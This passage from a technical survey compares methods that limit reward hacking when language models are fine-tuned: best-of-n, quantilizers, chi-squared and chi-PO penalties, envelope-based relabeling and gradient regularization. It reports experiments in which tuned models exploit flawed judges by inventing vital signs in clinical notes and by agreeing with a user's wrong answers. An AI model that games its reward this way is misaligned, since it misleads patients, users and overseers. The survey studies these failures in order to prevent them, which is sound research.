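Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. As shown earlier, this can make a behavior at most n times as common. With n = 1,000, the exploit with probability 10^-9 stays below 10^-6, and the developer doesn't need to know Δ to set this limit.

The reward range drops out because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two responses have the same reward:

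probability of y = F(y)^n − G(y)^n

Here F(y) is the chance that a random response scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. With n = 10, a response at the median keeps about 2% of its original probability. An exploit that scores far above every honest answer gains no more probability than one that scores just above them.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues, like many others, took this formula to be exact. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two independent responses are identical, so the error is negligible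 for long responses with distinct scores.

A 0/1 check produces many ties, so the formula can fail even for long responses. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it changes only the proportion of passing and failing answers, so its divergence can't exceed −log s, where s is the original success rate.

Knowing that best-of-n produced a policy gives a much tighter bound on how often it can show an exploit than knowing its KL divergence. By the limit in the previous section, an arbitrary policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats could show the exploit in up to 32% of its outputs. Best-of-1,000, whose divergence is at most 5.9 nats, shows it in at most one in a million outputs.

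The method can also beat the reference model often while staying within its limit. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is at most n/(n + 1), which is 99% at n = 100, and that the win rate comes close to this bound when no single response is very probable. However, every answer requires n samples. Developers can avoid this by training a model to imitate the chosen responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, but the limit of a factor of n doesn't automatically apply to the imitator.

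Choosing the best of n continuations for each block of text, instead of for the whole response, also saves samples. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth of the samples. But the limit then applies to each block, and the factors multiply across blocks. With n = 4 and 20 blocks, a response can become up to 4^20, or about 10^12, times more likely.

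A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, samples from the top fraction q of the reference model's outputs, ranked by reward. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others get probability zero, so no behavior can become more than 1/q times as common. Setting q to 0.001 gives the same limit as best-of-1,000.

For a given limit on the amplification factor, no policy has a higher average reward than the quantilizer. The way to maximize the average is to give the best output as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which happens exactly when the top fraction q is full. At a limit of 1,000, a random response from the reference model beats the quantilizer's response once in 2,000 comparisons and beats the best-of-1,000 response about once in 1,000. One can sample from a quantilizer by drawing responses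 from the reference model until one exceeds the threshold for the top fraction, which takes 1/q draws on average.

Both methods protect only against rare exploits. If an exploit has a reference probability of 0.001 and the highest reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always produces it, and best-of-1,000 sampling produces it 63% of the time.

### Penalties that charge more for large factors

The chi-squared divergence is the tuned model's average amplification factor minus 1, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus c times the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum:

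π(y)/π0(y) = (r(y) − μ)/(2c), or zero where r(y) is below μ

The constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The amplification factors average 1 under the reference model, and replacing negative values with zero can only raise their average, so (m0 − μ)/(2c) is at most 1, where m0 is the reference model's mean reward. Therefore

π(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1 + (r(y) − m0)/(2c) ≤ 1 + Δ/(2c)

With a chi-squared penalty, the largest factor grows in proportion to the reward range Δ, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. This matters most when the developer has misjudged Δ. Suppose both penalties are set to allow a factor of 1,000 at Δ = 1 (β = 0.145 for KL, c = 0.0005 for chi-squared), but the true range is 4. The chi-squared penalty then allows a factor of about 4,000, so the exploit of probability 10^-9 can reach 4 in a million outputs. The KL penalty allows a factor of 10^12, and the exploit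 can make up 99.9% of outputs.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared penalty can also protect the true reward. They assume that the training reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the reference model's outputs. Measure both in standard deviations from their means under the reference model. The training reward then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, tuning can change the average error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

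true gain ≥ (training gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)) / ρ

For example, if ρ is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 9, and the training reward rises by 2.5 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.875.

Under an ordinary KL penalty, the guarantee covers only a modest amount of tuning. If training rewards are normally distributed, a tilt that raises their mean by g standard deviations has a chi-squared divergence of exp(g²) − 1. At ρ = 0.8, the right-hand side turns negative once g exceeds about 1.33, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.9 nats and a β of 0.75 standard deviations. Past that point, the correlation no longer guarantees that the true reward rises, though it still may, as it does when the errors are independent and normal.

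A limit on the chi-squared divergence also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier example, the policy that aimed for rewards above a million had a far smaller KL divergence than the one that aimed for rewards above 1,000. But its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, compared with about 100,000 for the other policy, so it now gets the larger penalty. More generally, Cauchy-Schwarz implies that if the reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference model, its mean can rise by at most σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

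Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments. In the one with a language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The median true reward over five runs was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, compared with 16.37 for the untuned model. Both penalties prevented a collapse, but their medians differ by only 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and did well over a wider range of coefficients. The figures for each penalty use the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't have picked.

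In tasks with many steps, the choice of which distributions to compare in the penalty mattered more than the choice of divergence. In one simulated task, the policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the training reward put too much weight on the drug's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalizing changes in action probabilities left the true reward slightly below the reference policy's −72,600. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action raised it to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

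Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach the chi-squared penalty by studying a different problem. A developer learns a reward from a fixed set of comparisons between the reference model's responses, and the reward is least accurate where the data are sparse. Their coverage coefficient is the tuned model's average amplification factor, which equals chi-squared plus 1. It is large when the tuned model often gives responses that the data hardly cover. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep the model away from such responses.

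The proposed method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. In DPO, a response's reward equals β log z plus a constant, where z is its amplification factor. χPO replaces log z with z + log z, which amounts to combining the KL and chi-squared penalties. The logarithm keeps every factor above zero, which a chi-squared penalty alone does not do. At Δ/β = 20, the combined penalty allows a factor of at most about 18, compared with 490 million under a KL penalty.

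Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match any given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. For methods without this protection, the number typically depends on the worst coefficient of any policy the network could represent. The guarantee covers only errors from too little data, so if raters consistently overvalue flattery, more comparisons won't correct the reward. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences. An iterative version of χPO has a weaker guarantee, which requires better coverage.

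Laidlaw and colleagues consider this the closest work to their own and note that it is mainly theoretical and limited to learning from preferences. In both papers, a strict limit restricts rare correct answers as much as equally rare exploits. Raising either from 1 in 10,000 to 50% takes a KL divergence of 3.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500.

### Correct the reward before optimizing it

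Every limit so far restricts useful and harmful rare outputs alike. Correcting the reward can separate the two, but the developer has to find the outputs whose reward is too high. If those outputs are rare, expert labels on ordinary outputs usually miss them, as in the earlier simplified example by Dandapanthula and colleagues.

Their analysis shows how the choice of outputs to label affects the result. Let h be the true reward and r the corrected judge. The loss from tuning on r instead of h, measured by the penalized objective J, is at most

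C × variance of (h − r) / (2β)

The variance is taken over the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labeling. As r is gradually blended into h, each blend has its own tilted optimum. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any of these optima to its probability of being drawn for labeling. C is large if tuning could make some output common that the developer would rarely draw for labeling.

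Since h is unknown, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward reasonably close to the current judge. For each output, they take the highest probability that tuning on any of these rewards would give it. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. Any other distribution gives some output a smaller share, which makes the ratio of that output's highest probability to its share larger. The guarantee depends on the true reward being close to the judge, which the researchers say developers usually can't verify.

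They give two ways to sample from the envelope, both of which start from a model tuned on the uncorrected judge. The first is to draw outputs from this model and reject some of the more probable ones. If an output has probability s under the judge-tuned model, and S is the largest allowed difference between two outputs' corrections, an improbable output's chance of acceptance is

1 / (1 − s + s × exp(S/β))

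Rejection can be too slow to be practical. In one small simulation, it took about 240,000 draws per accepted output. The second way is to tune a model on the judge's score plus a bonus for outputs that are improbable under the judge-tuned model. In simulations with a few hundred possible outputs, this method reproduced the envelope when the researchers used natural-gradient steps, but a more common optimizer often failed when the penalty was weak. The researchers haven't demonstrated the method on full language model outputs.

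Their main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits. A larger Qwen3 model judged how complete each note was. The scoring guide gave credit for vital signs, so the judge overrated notes that included invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note with made-up figures for five vital signs, including a blood pressure of 120/80.

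GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, labeled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring guide. The researchers then tuned the note-writing model with DPO and repeated the whole procedure three times. The table gives the results after 128 updates. A note counts as a severe fabrication if it contains at least three invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra also rated quality from 0 to 1.

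| Source of the eight labeled notes | Severe fabrications | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary outputs | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

At a rate of 1.6%, eight ordinary notes have only a 12% chance of including a severe fabrication. The envelope labels prevented the harm but hardly improved quality over the untuned model. The 95% interval for the difference in severe fabrications is also wide, from 5 to 41 percentage points.

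Labeling notes straight from the judge-tuned model worked about as well as using the envelope. After 64 updates, severe fabrications appeared in 1 of 192 notes with this method, 4 with the envelope and 29 with ordinary labels. The acceptance formula helps explain why. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so corrections to two notes can differ by at most 2. With S = 2 and the β of 0.1 used for sampling, the formula accepts practically every note that has, for example, a surprisal of 200 nats under the judge-tuned model, so the envelope is the same as that model. The researchers instead adjusted S to aim for 80% acceptance, which would take an S of about 20 for such a note. Even then, 17 of the 24 notes each method chose were the same.

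A second experiment isolated the effect of labeling. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the tilted optimum exactly. The untuned model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tuning on the uncorrected judge at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. When 256 labels were used to correct the judge, the error rate was 33.5% with ordinary samples, 4.8% with samples from the judge-tuned model and 2.1% with the envelope. Labeling both answers to every question took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untuned model.

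Strengthening the penalty also helped and required no labels. At β = 1, the model tuned with the uncorrected judge had an error rate of 6.4%, still twice the untuned model's rate.

The envelope has a clearer advantage when a judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the judge-tuned model nearly always produced the most overrated one, so labeling its outputs corrected only that error, while the envelope covered all four. Retuning and relabeling in rounds should reveal the errors one at a time, but each round requires another training run.

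### Change the path of training

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. The gradient shows how the average reward changes with small changes to the network's weights. This method doesn't limit the amplification factor or correct the reward. To estimate the effect of the subtracted term, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and compute it again. In one experiment this added 90 milliseconds per step, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

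The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including every point where the average reward is at its maximum. The best policies under the original objective are therefore still the best under the new one, but training is more likely to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward is more accurate for a policy at a flat maximum. If real quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a reward that differs sharply between two of them must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs. The proof assumes responses that vary continuously and a policy with normally distributed outputs, so it doesn't directly cover language models, which write discrete tokens.

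A two-output softmax model shows how the method might hinder an exploit. If the exploit has probability p and earns A more reward than the good answer, the gradient with respect to the exploit's logit is A × p × (1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the exploit is either rare or nearly certain. The extra term therefore discourages the model from switching to the exploit but doesn't push it back afterward. In experiments where a language model judged the answers, the gradient grew as cheating began.

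The table compares the results with those of a KL penalty. The figures for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, are win rates against reference answers. The figures for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, are the percentages of test problems solved.

| Task, reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
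| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The GSM8K results are more convincing than the AlpacaFarm results because they measure how many problems the model solves. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so a policy that exploited that model's biases would have scored well.

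On harder mathematics problems, the method also kept training from favoring easy ones. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of problem types reached 16.2% with the method. Without it, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favor an exploit if the reward has a broad, flat region of mistaken high scores. They saw no such case, but silence from a teacher, or flattery, might be one, since many similar responses could earn the same undeserved reward. Their runs had no KL penalty, so the amplification bound did not apply. A developer could combine the method with a KL penalty, because the method's extra term would leave the tilted optimum unchanged.

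### Matching the limit to what is known

The choice depends on how well the developer knows the reward range Δ, the exploit's reference probability p and the reward's errors. If Δ is unknown, clipping the reward or passing it through a sigmoid gives it a known range. The cautious imitator proposed by Cohen and colleagues would in theory lower p, but nobody has built a practical version.

| What the developer knows | Suitable limit |
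|---|---|
| Δ is fixed, and p is well below δ | A KL penalty with β of at least Δ/ln(δ/p) |
| p is well below δ, but Δ is unknown or unlimited | Best-of-n with n up to δ/p, or a quantilizer with q of at least p/δ |
| Δ is known only roughly, and sampling many answers per request is too expensive | A chi-squared penalty, alone or with a KL penalty |
| p is above δ | A corrected reward or a different reference model, since no limit on amplification is enough |
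| p is unknown, but experts can label some outputs | Labels on outputs from a judge-tuned model or the envelope, followed by a penalty |
| The reward's errors are unknown, and the task needs large amplification | Gradient regularization, with independent ratings to decide when to stop, but no guarantee |
| The reward is an exact check of what the developer wants | A weak penalty or none |
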